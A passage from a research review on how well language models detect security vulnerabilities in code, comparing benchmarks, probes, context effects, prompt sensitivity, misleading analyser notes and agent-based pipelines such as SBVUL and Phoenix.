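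By this measure, GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing in 2024. Its percentages correspond to 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones, a net score of 4.6 points. If the fix had not affected its answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

### Sixty-eight models on the same test

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave the test to 68 models. They ran seven, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, through commercial services on up to 200 pairs from each of five public benchmarks, including PrimeVul, and on 1,000 pairs from a set they had pooled from three sources. The other 61, open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, received only the 1,000 pooled pairs. Every model got the same prompt, with instructions to give a verdict on the first line and then a short justification. Each model judged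 each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

The seven commercial-service models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs correct, depending on the model and the benchmark. Their results on the pooled set were:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
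| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but only the fifth-highest net score. It flagged both versions as vulnerable in 82% of the pairs, which raises F1. Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the both-flagged rate but only 0.16 with the pair-correct rate, and the second correlation could easily be zero.

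The formula for F1 explains why. If s is the net score as a fraction and p is the share of all functions that the model flags, then

F1 = (2p + s) / (1 + 2p)

Opus 4.8 flags 63.1% of all functions (p = 0.631), and its flag rate is 15.8 percentage points higher on vulnerable functions than on patched ones (s = 0.158). This gives an F1 of 0.628. If it had the same overall flag rate but didn't respond to the fix at all, its F1 would still be 0.558. A program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than that of Opus 4.8.

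The pair-correct rate can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs correct than Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many, calling the patched version vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe. When Qwen3-8B gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 90% for Opus 4.8.

### Working through the figures for Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 flagged 71.0% of the vulnerable functions (17.7% + 53.3%) and 55.2% of the patched ones (53.3% + 1.9%). Its overall flag rate was the average of the two, 63.1%. The next table compares its results with those of a model that flags functions at that rate and ignores the fix:

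| Outcome | Baseline for p = 0.631 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reversed | 23.3% | 1.9% |
| Both flagged | 39.8% | 53.3% |
| Both cleared | 13.6% | 27.1% |

Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on both versions in 80.4% of the pairs, compared with 53.4% for the baseline. We would expect this if its verdict depended mostly on the text that the versions share. When its verdicts differed, it was nearly always right about which version was vulnerable, so it does respond to some fixes.

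For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would if they were independent. Most of the other four flagged all or nearly all functions, so they had almost no disagreements to measure.

The net score, which is the correct rate minus the reversed rate, could not be distinguished from zero for 37 of the 68 models. All 37 were open models. Another 30 models had a clearly positive score, between 3 and 22 points, and one had a clearly negative score. The best open model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B altered so that it no longer refuses requests, scored 21.9 points, about the same as Grok 4.3. The unaltered version scored 20.5. Seven models with extra security training all scored below 5 points.

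Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether technical choices could explain the low scores. Some studies look for a verdict in a fixed place, while others have a second model judge what the answer concluded. Switching between these methods changed the typical model's pair-correct rate by 0.1 percentage points. One exception was an altered version of gpt-oss-20b, which wrote "vulnerable" at the top of nearly every answer, even when its analysis reached the opposite conclusion. Reading the analysis instead raised its pair-correct rate from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. Allowing GPT-5.2 to write 32 times as much made little difference, though the researchers tested this on only 90 pairs.

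The results on PrimeVul show little clear progress since 2024. Opus 4.8 got 9% of 200 pairs correct and reversed 4%, so its net score was close to GPT-4's. Grok 4.3 did better, with 18% correct and 4% reversed. The prompts in the two studies differed, and with 200 pairs the pair-correct rates are uncertain by about 5 points either way. The newer study doesn't include Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better.

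### The same models on newer flaws

A model may have seen old vulnerabilities and their fixes during training. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) therefore splits 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched Linux code by date; 103 of the pairs come from flaws that became public in 2025. When a flaw involved several functions or files, the model was given all the relevant code.

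On the older pairs, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples but cleared only 4.5% of the patched ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and cleared 93.6%. Both were about 50% accurate, so accuracy alone would hide this difference. The pattern held on the flaws from 2025, where DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable samples and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 4.8%. Telling the models which type of weakness to look for barely helped either one.

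Further training could make a model flag far fewer vulnerable samples or far more. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 31.2% of the older vulnerable samples before this training, 1.0% after training on PrimeVul, and 90.4% after training on another dataset, VDISC. Neither trained version was more than 50% accurate. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that the training changed how readily the model flagged code but did not teach it to recognise flaws. They trained only three models, all small by current standards, so their result may not apply to the strongest ones.

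### A signal inside the models

A model can misjudge whether a function is vulnerable even if it has computed something that would distinguish the vulnerable version from the patched one. As a model processes code, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell the two versions apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information related to the answer.

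Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the activations from the 1,000 pooled pairs and always tested them on software projects that the probes had not seen. A probe was right about a pair if it gave the vulnerable version the higher score. The researchers compared this with three ways of getting an answer from six of the open models:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The model's written verdict, with ties decided by a coin | 50–57% |
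| The probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the code is vulnerable | 45–55% |
| An "activation oracle", a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations | 43–52% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

A written verdict allows only two answers, so the vulnerable and patched versions often get the same one. These ties can't explain the gap, because using the probability of "yes", which can differ slightly between the versions, did no better.

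But the probe's 81–82% is less impressive than it looks. Fixes tend to add code, and the patched version was the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always picked the shorter version would beat the probe without reading a line. The researchers therefore looked separately at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. They also looked at 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, and added a comparison with a method that only counts words and symbols:

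| Pairs | Linear probe | Counting words and symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lengths within 5% | 78% | 64% |
| Patch removed code | 55% | 45% |

The probe figures are medians across 67 models. The first row shows that the activations contain a signal that neither length nor word counts fully explain. The second row suggests that this signal depends on something that patches add. Many fixes add a check that a number is within bounds or that a piece of memory exists. A probe that detected such checks would do well on most pairs, even if it couldn't tell whether the function needed them. It would fail when the right fix was to delete something.

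Cichoń and Dmitruk showed that the low scores don't come from a complete lack of usable information in the function's text. But their probe learned from labelled pairs, and nobody has shown that the models use the same signal when they produce a verdict. One way to test this, which they did not try, would be to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the verdict changes. They also didn't train a probe only on pairs of equal length, or on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the result comes from the text itself.

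### Comparing two versions is easier than judging one

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a similar signal in eight open models reading C code. They averaged the activations for vulnerable and patched functions separately, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. The vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its patch in about 83–88% of new pairs, depending on the model. But a probe trained to classify functions one at a time ranked a vulnerable function above a randomly chosen secure one only about 65% of the time.

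These two results are compatible because functions differ from each other much more than a function differs from its patched version, and comparing the two versions cancels out everything they share. Height works the same way. People are about a centimetre shorter in the evening than in the morning, so if you have both measurements for one person, you can easily tell which came first. But you can infer almost nothing about the time of day from a single height, because people differ from each other by far more than a centimetre.

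Probes on the same models were much better at distinguishing types of weakness, such as memory errors and database attacks, scoring about 91% on average. But a function that handles memory and one that builds a database query look different whether or not either has a flaw. So this result is stronger evidence that the activations represent the kind of code in a function than that they represent whether it is safe.

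Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in code review, where both versions are available, to flag edits that move code towards the riskier side. This would test directly for security drift. However, they warn that the direction may partly distinguish code before an edit from code after it, whatever the edit did. In their data, the later version is always the safer one. In security drift, the later version is the riskier one, so a detector that had learned to recognise edited code would approve the edits it was meant to catch. Researchers would need many pairs from ordinary refactoring to separate the two explanations, but Melo and colleagues found only a C++ collection with 16 examples.

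Lu and colleagues' results also suggest caution about signals a model learns from pairs. They trained CodeBERT, which has only 125 million parameters, to represent the two versions of a function differently. It got 32.6% of the 432 test pairs correct and reversed 12.0%, a net score of 20.6 points. On 111 pairs from flaws made public in May 2025, later than any of its training data, it got 18 correct and reversed 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

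The individual verdicts were uneven too. CodeBERT's estimated probability that the function was vulnerable fell from 74% to 26% when the fix added `|| set->dead`. In another pair, the fix added a check that memory allocation had succeeded, but the estimate went from 99.8% to 99.9%.

### Wrong labels and undecidable pairs

Some of the failures in all these studies may be due to errors in the benchmarks. Older datasets labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often change other code in the same commit. Ding and colleagues checked samples by hand or relied on earlier checks, and estimated that these automatic labels were 25% to 60% accurate. For PrimeVul, they labelled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. In samples of 50 functions, 86% of the labels from the first rule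 and 92% from the second were correct.

In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the labels by running the code. Their agents rebuilt the old versions of each project, searched for an input that triggered the flaw, and checked whether the failure came from the labelled function. They attempted this for all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in PrimeVul and two older datasets. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0%, could not decide about 22.3%, and failed to test the remaining 1.5%. Two human reviewers agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and rejections they sampled. PrimeVul's error rate is probably lower than the combined figure, because the other two datasets' labels were much less accurate in the earlier checks.

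Wrong labels limit what even a perfect detector could score. If 19% of the pairs had no real flaw in the labelled function, a perfect detector would report no flaw in either version of those pairs, be marked wrong, and get at most 81% of all pairs correct. Even if every undecided and untested label were also wrong, the limit would be about 57%, far above the 6–25% that the seven models achieved, so labels alone can't explain the low scores. Results on the pooled set support this. Half of its 1,000 pairs come from flaws that somebody had reproduced by running the program, yet the models scored about as badly on it as on the other benchmarks.

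A correct label doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the flaw from the function alone. Zibaeirad and Vieira give an example from Linux, CVE-2024-41010, in which the program used a yes-or-no value to record whether an object was in use. Several parts of the system could use the object at once, so the program needed to count them to avoid freeing the memory while something still depended on it. Inside the affected function, the only difference is that the old version calls `tcx_miniq_set_active` and the patched one calls `tcx_miniq_inc`. Both calls look reasonable, and the mistake is visible only in another file, which defines the record as a yes-or-no value.

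*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that many of the PrimeVul samples its researchers inspected lacked the context needed for a reliable judgement. Nobody knows what share of the pairs this affects. Cichoń and Dmitruk also did not measure how well people do on them, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 25% and 100% the models could close.

The 68-model study covers only pairs of C or C++ functions, and many flaws in those languages involve memory errors that languages such as Python largely prevent. It used a single prompt, although the prompt's wording is known to affect results on this task. Four of the five public benchmarks are older than every model in the study, so some models may have seen the answers, which would inflate their scores.

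Even so, Melo and colleagues note that language models have discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems. An agent that can search the whole project and run the code has much more evidence than a model that sees one function.

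## Why small changes of meaning go unnoticed

Models often give a function the same verdict before and after a security fix, and faulty benchmark labels explain only part of this. Showing a model more code should help if it lacks information, but could distract it if it has the information and doesn't use it.

### A missing line leaves nothing to look at

Suppose a revision deletes the file server's path check. The statement that opens the file is unchanged and looks just as it would in a safe program. A reviewer can find a wrong comparison by reading the line that contains it, but to find the deletion, the reviewer has to know that the server needs a path check, look for one, and establish that it's missing.

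Language models may have a further difficulty with deletions because most of them rely on attention, a mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. Unlike a wrong line, a deleted line has no tokens that can receive weight. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *AbsenceBench* as the reason models overlook omissions. They gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. On code changes from GitHub, the best F1 was 40%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the models also looked for added lines, and all three scored at least 86% on code changes.

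That comparison overstates the difference, because the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. A sentence about wizards stands out in a program much more than an unnecessary line of code would.

In another test, the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line". Without extra reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 36% to 65%. We would expect this if models need something to attend to, but the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The same model scored over 90% on sequences of numbers, so attention does not make gaps impossible to find. All 14 models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

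A reviewer often has no original to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of how models review answer keys, tests this case with questions drawn from WordNet, a database of English words. Three models received lists of acceptable answers, some intact, some with two wrong entries added, and some with two correct entries deleted.

| Model | Caught added entries | Restored deleted entries | Correct entries removed per intact list | Unsupported entries added per intact list |
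| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more entries than the others, but it also added more than five unsupported ones to each intact list. Part of the gap between the first two columns comes from the task itself, because a list has only a few entries to remove, while a missing entry could be almost any word. The smallest model removed two correct entries from the average intact list, so it probably caught some wrong entries by luck.

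*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same problem in models that check clinical notes. A model can quote a wrong dose as evidence, but an omission leaves no text to quote. A panel that checked the suspected errors confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses and 6.1% of the omissions. Either most of the suspected omissions weren't real, or the panel couldn't confirm those that were.

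Together, these results are good evidence that models are worse at noticing omissions than additions, and weaker evidence that attention is the reason. None of the experiments tested whether models miss a removed security check more often than an equally harmful wrong line.

### When the deciding fact is outside the function

Whether a missing check matters often depends on code elsewhere. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) describe a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides the size of an array by a number called `num_splits`. If that number is 0, the program crashes. But the function's callers might all reject 0 beforehand, and nobody can tell from the function alone whether they do.

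To find out how common this is, the researchers took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets. Two of them read every function together with its fix and agreed that 151 of the 300 were the source of a vulnerability. Confirming the flaw required information from outside the function in all 151 cases. In 43–52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was what another function does, and in 40–47% it was what values the callers pass in. The rest depended on things like type definitions and global settings. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and were able to invent surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

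The figure of 151 out of 151 partly reflects the rule for deciding which function was vulnerable. If a check could go in either a function or its caller, only the function was counted as vulnerable, and a flaw of that kind always depends on the caller.

A model can also have evidence of a flaw that it can't confirm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some caller passes a dangerous value to a function that doesn't check for it. The function then has a 30% chance of being vulnerable, and a fix that adds the check inside the function lowers that chance to 0 for this flaw. A model that flags anything above 50% would clear both versions, so missing context can explain why the two verdicts match. The model should still consider the unpatched version riskier. But in Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiment, the probability that six open models gave to "yes" ranked the pairs no better than guessing. Missing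 context can't explain that result for pairs where the fix is a visible check.

Models also make different assumptions about code they can't see. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Gemini tends to flag a function as vulnerable on plausible local evidence, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more often don't flag it if the answer depends on missing code. Gemini alone detected 12 of the vulnerable samples but also raised more false alarms. Some of the variation in how often models flag code may therefore come from different assumptions about q.

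A direct way to test whether models fail for lack of information or lack of ability is to give them the information. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) added the functions that call the code under review and the functions it calls. Only three of 12 comparisons between amounts of context showed a statistically significant difference, and in all three the models did better with less context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned models made poor use of surrounding code that had not been selected for relevance.

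Carefully chosen context helps. *ChainVul* (2026) added code that followed the chain of operations leading to each flaw, and F1 rose by 7.5–13.0% on cases that needed the extra context. But choosing code this way requires already knowing the flaw's cause, and a reviewer usually doesn't.

Agents can search for the relevant code themselves. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) gave coding agents access to whole projects with 155 known flaws. Codex found 99 of them and Claude Code found 127, so both agents found most of the flaws in this set. The flaws the agents missed tended to involve larger files. These counts don't include false alarms, so they can't be compared with scores on vulnerable-patched pairs.

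A model with access to the whole project may still not use what it finds. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) attributes many errors to "premature discharge", in which a model decides too early that the code meets a safety requirement. Its tool, LeanGuard, uses a theorem prover to test whether a check protects the operation in question. LeanGuard had a higher F1 than the best alternative in all 15 settings, including those that used agents with access to the whole project. For flaws in which a program frees the same memory twice, F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.54.

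There is good evidence that missing information causes errors on isolated functions, but it doesn't explain all of them. Information can also be missing when a reviewer has both versions of the code. For example, a developer might delete a check because every caller already performs it, and the reviewer can confirm this only by reading the callers' code.

### One character in the prompt

A detector can sometimes score well without understanding the program. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function. Its F1 score was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.96 for the best published method, but only 0.11 on another, compared with 0.48, so this shortcut doesn't work on every dataset. The experiment shows that a model could use word frequencies this way, but it doesn't show whether language models do.

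More direct evidence comes from changing the wording of a request, though it concerns how models write code rather than how they judge it. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to programming tasks that come with separate tests for function and security. They altered one character, altered three characters or swapped a whole token for a similar one, then gave the altered tasks to three open coding models.

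One task asked for a Python function that unpacks an archive into a given directory and returns `True` if it succeeds and `False` "otherwise, if any error occurs". DeepSeek-Coder's answer to the original prompt checked that each file would be written inside the directory. When the comma after "otherwise" was changed to a V, the model left out the check, so a file named `../../etc/passwd` in the archive could be written outside the directory.

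Even the version with the check has the same flaw as the file server, because it compares the paths without a final slash. It still passed the benchmark's security tests.

The researchers tried 18 changes at each token, more than 1,800 in total for this prompt, so a few dramatic cases were likely. At most positions where the wording mattered, only a few of the 18 changes had an effect. Some made the code safer, but overall they did more harm than good. The models ran on a setting that almost always gave the same result when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random variation in the output didn't cause these effects.

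Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the models' code would be both functional and secure. The probes used the models' activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

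| Kind of weakness | Example | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input handling | Leaving out a check on a file path | 0.753 |
| Secure defaults | Choosing a weak encryption setting | 0.674 |

The researchers suggest that a model settles a function's overall shape early, including whether it has a check, but picks an individual setting only when it reaches that point in the code. If so, probes that read the activations while the model writes should predict the secure-defaults failures better. Nobody has tested this yet. They sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand, and the groups overlap. One encryption weakness scored 0.761, and one input-handling weakness scored 0.640.

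Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, removed one phrase at a time from 150 programming requests. Three open models wrote code for 4,320 shortened requests in each of C, Java and Python, and CodeQL scanned the code for vulnerabilities. In C and Java, shortening the requests made little overall difference to the share of vulnerable programs. In Python, where the effects were strongest, 37–41% of programs were vulnerable with the full requests and 39–45% with the shortened ones.

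Rates of vulnerable code were much higher when the phrase was removed from a later sentence of a Python request, reaching 100% for two models when it came from the sixth. The requests themselves may explain this more than the removals do, since only long requests have a sixth sentence, and those tasks may lead to vulnerable code even when nothing is removed. The researchers compared each position with the rest of the dataset, not with the same requests in full.

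Removing clauses that begin with words like "unless" from prompts was also associated with somewhat more vulnerabilities in Python. But deleting a condition changes the request, so the model may have just followed the new one. Only changes that no reader would take as an instruction, like the stray V, test the effect of surface form alone.

The evidence is therefore strong that surface form affects what these older open models write. When models judge code, harmless edits can change their verdicts too.

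### Right verdict, wrong reason

A model can reach a correct verdict on code without understanding it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function. The flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which read past the end of a block of memory. The model described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice" and attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, so a developer who followed its explanation would fix the wrong line.

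To measure how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, the researchers tested ten models on the vulnerable and patched versions of code with 114 real flaws. Each model had to give a verdict and name the root cause. GPT-5 compared each answer with a human-checked reference, and its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers about 95% of the time. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong reasoning. Even the strongest models reasoned correctly about both versions in under 30% of pairs.

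Lu and colleagues' figure doesn't support their conclusion that a model that has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. For example, if a model explains the flaw correctly in 50 of 100 pairs and gets both versions right in 29, it understood the fix in 29 of those 50 pairs, or 58%.

The 30.3% also needs context because only 52.5% of the 4,560 answers gave the right verdict, barely better than a coin flip. A model that guesses will often be right for the wrong reason. The study shows that the explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether a model used its stated reasoning to reach its verdict or made up the reasoning to fit.

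The researchers sorted the faulty reasoning into 12 types. One of the most common was ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check already in the code. This would explain why models flag patched functions, since the patch is often such a check. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. A model correctly reported that a program used memory after freeing it, but only because it wrongly assumed that a particular function freed the memory.

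Wrong reasons matter in code review because developers act on them. In an example from *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a code change lacked a check that the user owned the data. The reviewer blocked the change for a different reason, the way a web page displayed a secret. If the developer fixed only the display, the ownership check would still be missing. A model can also know the relevant rule and reach the wrong verdict, as when one explained Python's division rule correctly but still approved a conversion that broke it.

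The gap between a model's reasoning and its verdict is well documented. It shows that a verdict alone is poor evidence of understanding, but it does not explain why the model misunderstood the code.

### Trusting notes that call the code safe

Reviewers rarely see bare code. They also see comments, descriptions and reports from other tools, and some of these may be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models handle this with pairs from PrimeVul. They wrote a static analyser that lists the risky operations in a function and the checks that protect each one. Then they falsified some of its notes in two ways:

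- A false assurance told the model that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked.
- A false alarm told the model that a patched function lacked the check it had.

The model could refute either kind by reading the code. One false assurance was that line 12 checks that a number isn't negative, but line 12 was just `return -1;`.

The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations. For the model deepseek-chat, the results were:

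| | True notes | False notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 75% | 64% (false assurance) |
| Patched functions cleared | 67% | 79% (false alarm) |

The false assurances misled the model, but the false alarms made it more accurate. When told in a note that a check was missing, the model searched for it and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

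To compare models that flag code at different rates, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

shift from assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

shift from alarms = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second. If every answer for deepseek-chat contained a verdict, the shifts are 36 − 25 = +11 points and 21 − 33 = −12 points, so the asymmetry is 23 points. It averaged 16 points across seven more models, which the researchers tested after fixing their hypothesis. It was positive for all of them except Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the claims in the notes.

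These models could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it. Checking each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances, 79% of the false alarms, and only 2% of the true assurances. Giving it the results of such checks before the review raised its detection of vulnerable functions from 54% to 66% on new pairs with false assurances. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

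This explanation has the strongest causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the notes and the models' verdicts changed. But it applies only when misleading evidence is present. Adding true notes about every risky operation raised accuracy by only two points, so the models' other errors don't come from a lack of such notes.

Drift could easily produce false assurances, for example when a revision removes a check but leaves the comment "path already validated". Liu and Gao tested notes from an analyser, not leftover comments, so how large an effect such comments have is unknown.

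### Telling the explanations apart

Liu and Gao's asymmetry could arise because models trust reassuring notes or because absences are hard to notice. A model can refute a false alarm by finding a check, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that there is no check. The near-equal rates of 76% and 79% favour trust as the explanation. But a function often had several false claims, and deepseek-chat refuted all of them in 48 of 57 patched functions and only 36 of 57 vulnerable ones. Absences therefore still seem to cause some difficulty, at least for the one model tested.

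Similarly, a reviewer may miss a change because it lacks information or because it lacks ability, and the evidence points to both. Most of the explanations can also apply in the same review. Suppose the file server's path check is gone, the code around it looks unchanged, a comment still describes the path as valid, and the caller that should have checked it is in another file. The reviewer might miss the deletion for any of these reasons, and might still reject the change because of an unrelated problem.

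An experiment could separate them by starting with two faulty revisions of the file server. One deletes the path check. The other keeps it but only tests whether the path starts with `/`, which every resolved path does, so the check always passes. Both revisions serve the same files, but only the first is missing code. The researchers would then show or hide the calling code, add or leave out a false comment, and reword the program without changing its behaviour. They would need many such programs, including some in which the caller already checks the path, so the deletion is harmless. Each model would have to supply a request that exposes the fault, and the researchers would run it to rule out lucky guesses.

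If the main problem is that models overlook missing code, they should catch the useless check more often than the deleted one, even when they can see all the code. If they mainly lack information, showing them the calling code should help them tell harmful deletions from harmless ones. If they rely on surface form, rewording alone should change their answers. If reassuring comments mislead them, the false comment should lower detection of both faults. A larger drop for the deleted check would mean that reassurance makes missing code even harder to notice.

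## What improves detection

Each of these explanations suggests a remedy. A model that lacks information may do better with access to the whole project, and one that decides too early may do better if a second step checks the first. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tried both remedies together.

### Finding the dangerous statement, then checking it

SBVUL examines one C or C++ function at a time. An agent first reads the function and lists the statements an attacker might be able to exploit, with a line number and a reason for each. It can search the project for related code. A second agent then investigates each statement on this list without seeing the rest of the first agent's work. It marks each one confirmed, ruled out or uncertain, and may confirm a statement only on evidence it has gathered from the code. SBVUL calls the function vulnerable if the second agent confirms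 at least one statement.

The researchers ran SBVUL on 200 PrimeVul pairs from 104 projects. The net score is again the correct rate minus the reversed rate:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 42.0% | 51.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 39.0% | 49.5% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 36.5 |
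| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5% | 54.0% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 4.5% | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 23.5% | 18.0% | 53.5% | 5.0% | 18.5 |

When Cichoń and Dmitruk showed Opus 4.8 single PrimeVul functions, it got 9% of the pairs correct. Opus 5.5 got 42% when Pinzger and colleagues also gave it access to the project, but they never tested it on the function alone, so much of the gain may come from the newer model. Opus 5.5 also made little use of the project. In the first phase, it used its search and reading tools an average of 2.3 times per function, while DeepSeek used them 33 times and did worse.

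The evidence for the second phase is stronger because the two phases can be compared on the same functions. In the first phase, Opus 5.5 listed 250 statements that were exploitable and 1,567 that were not. The second phase, at extra-high effort, kept 230 of the correct statements and 501 of the wrong ones, so it removed about two-thirds of the wrong statements and only 8% of the correct ones. Qwen's second phase was much less reliable and removed almost half of its correct statements.

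Pinzger and colleagues also list three earlier systems that used GPT-4o on all 435 pairs. One had an agent propose flaws and a second agent rank them, and got 10.1% of the pairs correct. Another had four agents debate the code and got 18.6%. The third described the function's structure and the flow of data through it, along with common types of weakness, and got 33.8%. This suggests choosing the right information can help more than adding another agent.

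Even with the second phase, Opus 5.5 confirmed a flaw in 54% of the patched functions. If it flagged ordinary functions just as often, and 3% of functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul as a whole, a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions for each vulnerable one.

To score the system, the researchers marked the statements in each vulnerable function that perform the unsafe operation. In 113 of the 200 functions (56%), the fix changed none of these statements and typically added a check before one of them. When drift deletes such a check, a reviewer who reads only the changed lines would see the deletion but not the statement it had protected.

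The results probably overstate SBVUL's performance on omissions, because the researchers replaced four pairs in which the flaw was a missing statement whose effect showed only in other functions. Five of the remaining flaws involved mismanaged resources such as memory. In the main first-phase runs, every model found the same one of these and missed the other four.

### How 42% becomes 75.5%

In the 42% result, any flag on a patched function counts as an error, whatever flaw the model reports. Pinzger and colleagues also used a second rule that considers the model's explanation. A flagged vulnerable function counts as correct only if another model judges that the explanation matches the real flaw. A flagged patched function counts as an error only if the explanation names the flaw that the developers fixed. Under this rule, Opus 5.5 got 151 pairs correct (75.5%) instead of 84.

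The rule is stricter than the first for vulnerable functions, so the whole increase comes from the patched ones. Opus 5.5 had flagged 108 patched functions. The other scores published under the same rule imply that it named the fixed flaw in only 18 or 19 of them and reported a different problem in the other 90 or so.

This undercuts the researchers' conclusion that models often don't recognise that a patch removed the vulnerability. Opus 5.5 seems to have made this mistake in fewer than one in ten patched functions. Stricter scores combine it with a different mistake, reporting an unrelated problem. The low pair scores in earlier studies that counted only the verdict may also combine the two.

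But the lenient rule doesn't penalize any unrelated complaint, even an invented one. Nobody checked whether the 90 or so complaints were justified. Some may point to real flaws that the patch didn't address, while others would waste a developer's time. The 75.5% therefore better indicates whether Opus 5.5 can tell that a particular flaw is gone, and the 42% better indicates whether its verdict on a whole function is useful.

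### Checking code against a contract

A reviewer who knows exactly what a function must guarantee has an easier task than one who has to look for anything wrong. For the file server, the guarantee might be: given a published directory, when a user requests a path, the server returns a file only if the file lies inside that directory. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, call such a statement a behavioural contract. Their system, Phoenix, uses three agents:

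1. The first cuts both versions of a function down to the lines that matter for the flaw.
2. The second writes a contract in the given-when-then form.
3. The third receives one version and judges whether it satisfies the contract.

Phoenix, using models of only 9 and 14 billion parameters, classified both versions correctly in 275 of 427 PrimeVul pairs (64.4%), compared with 85 (19.9%) without the contract.

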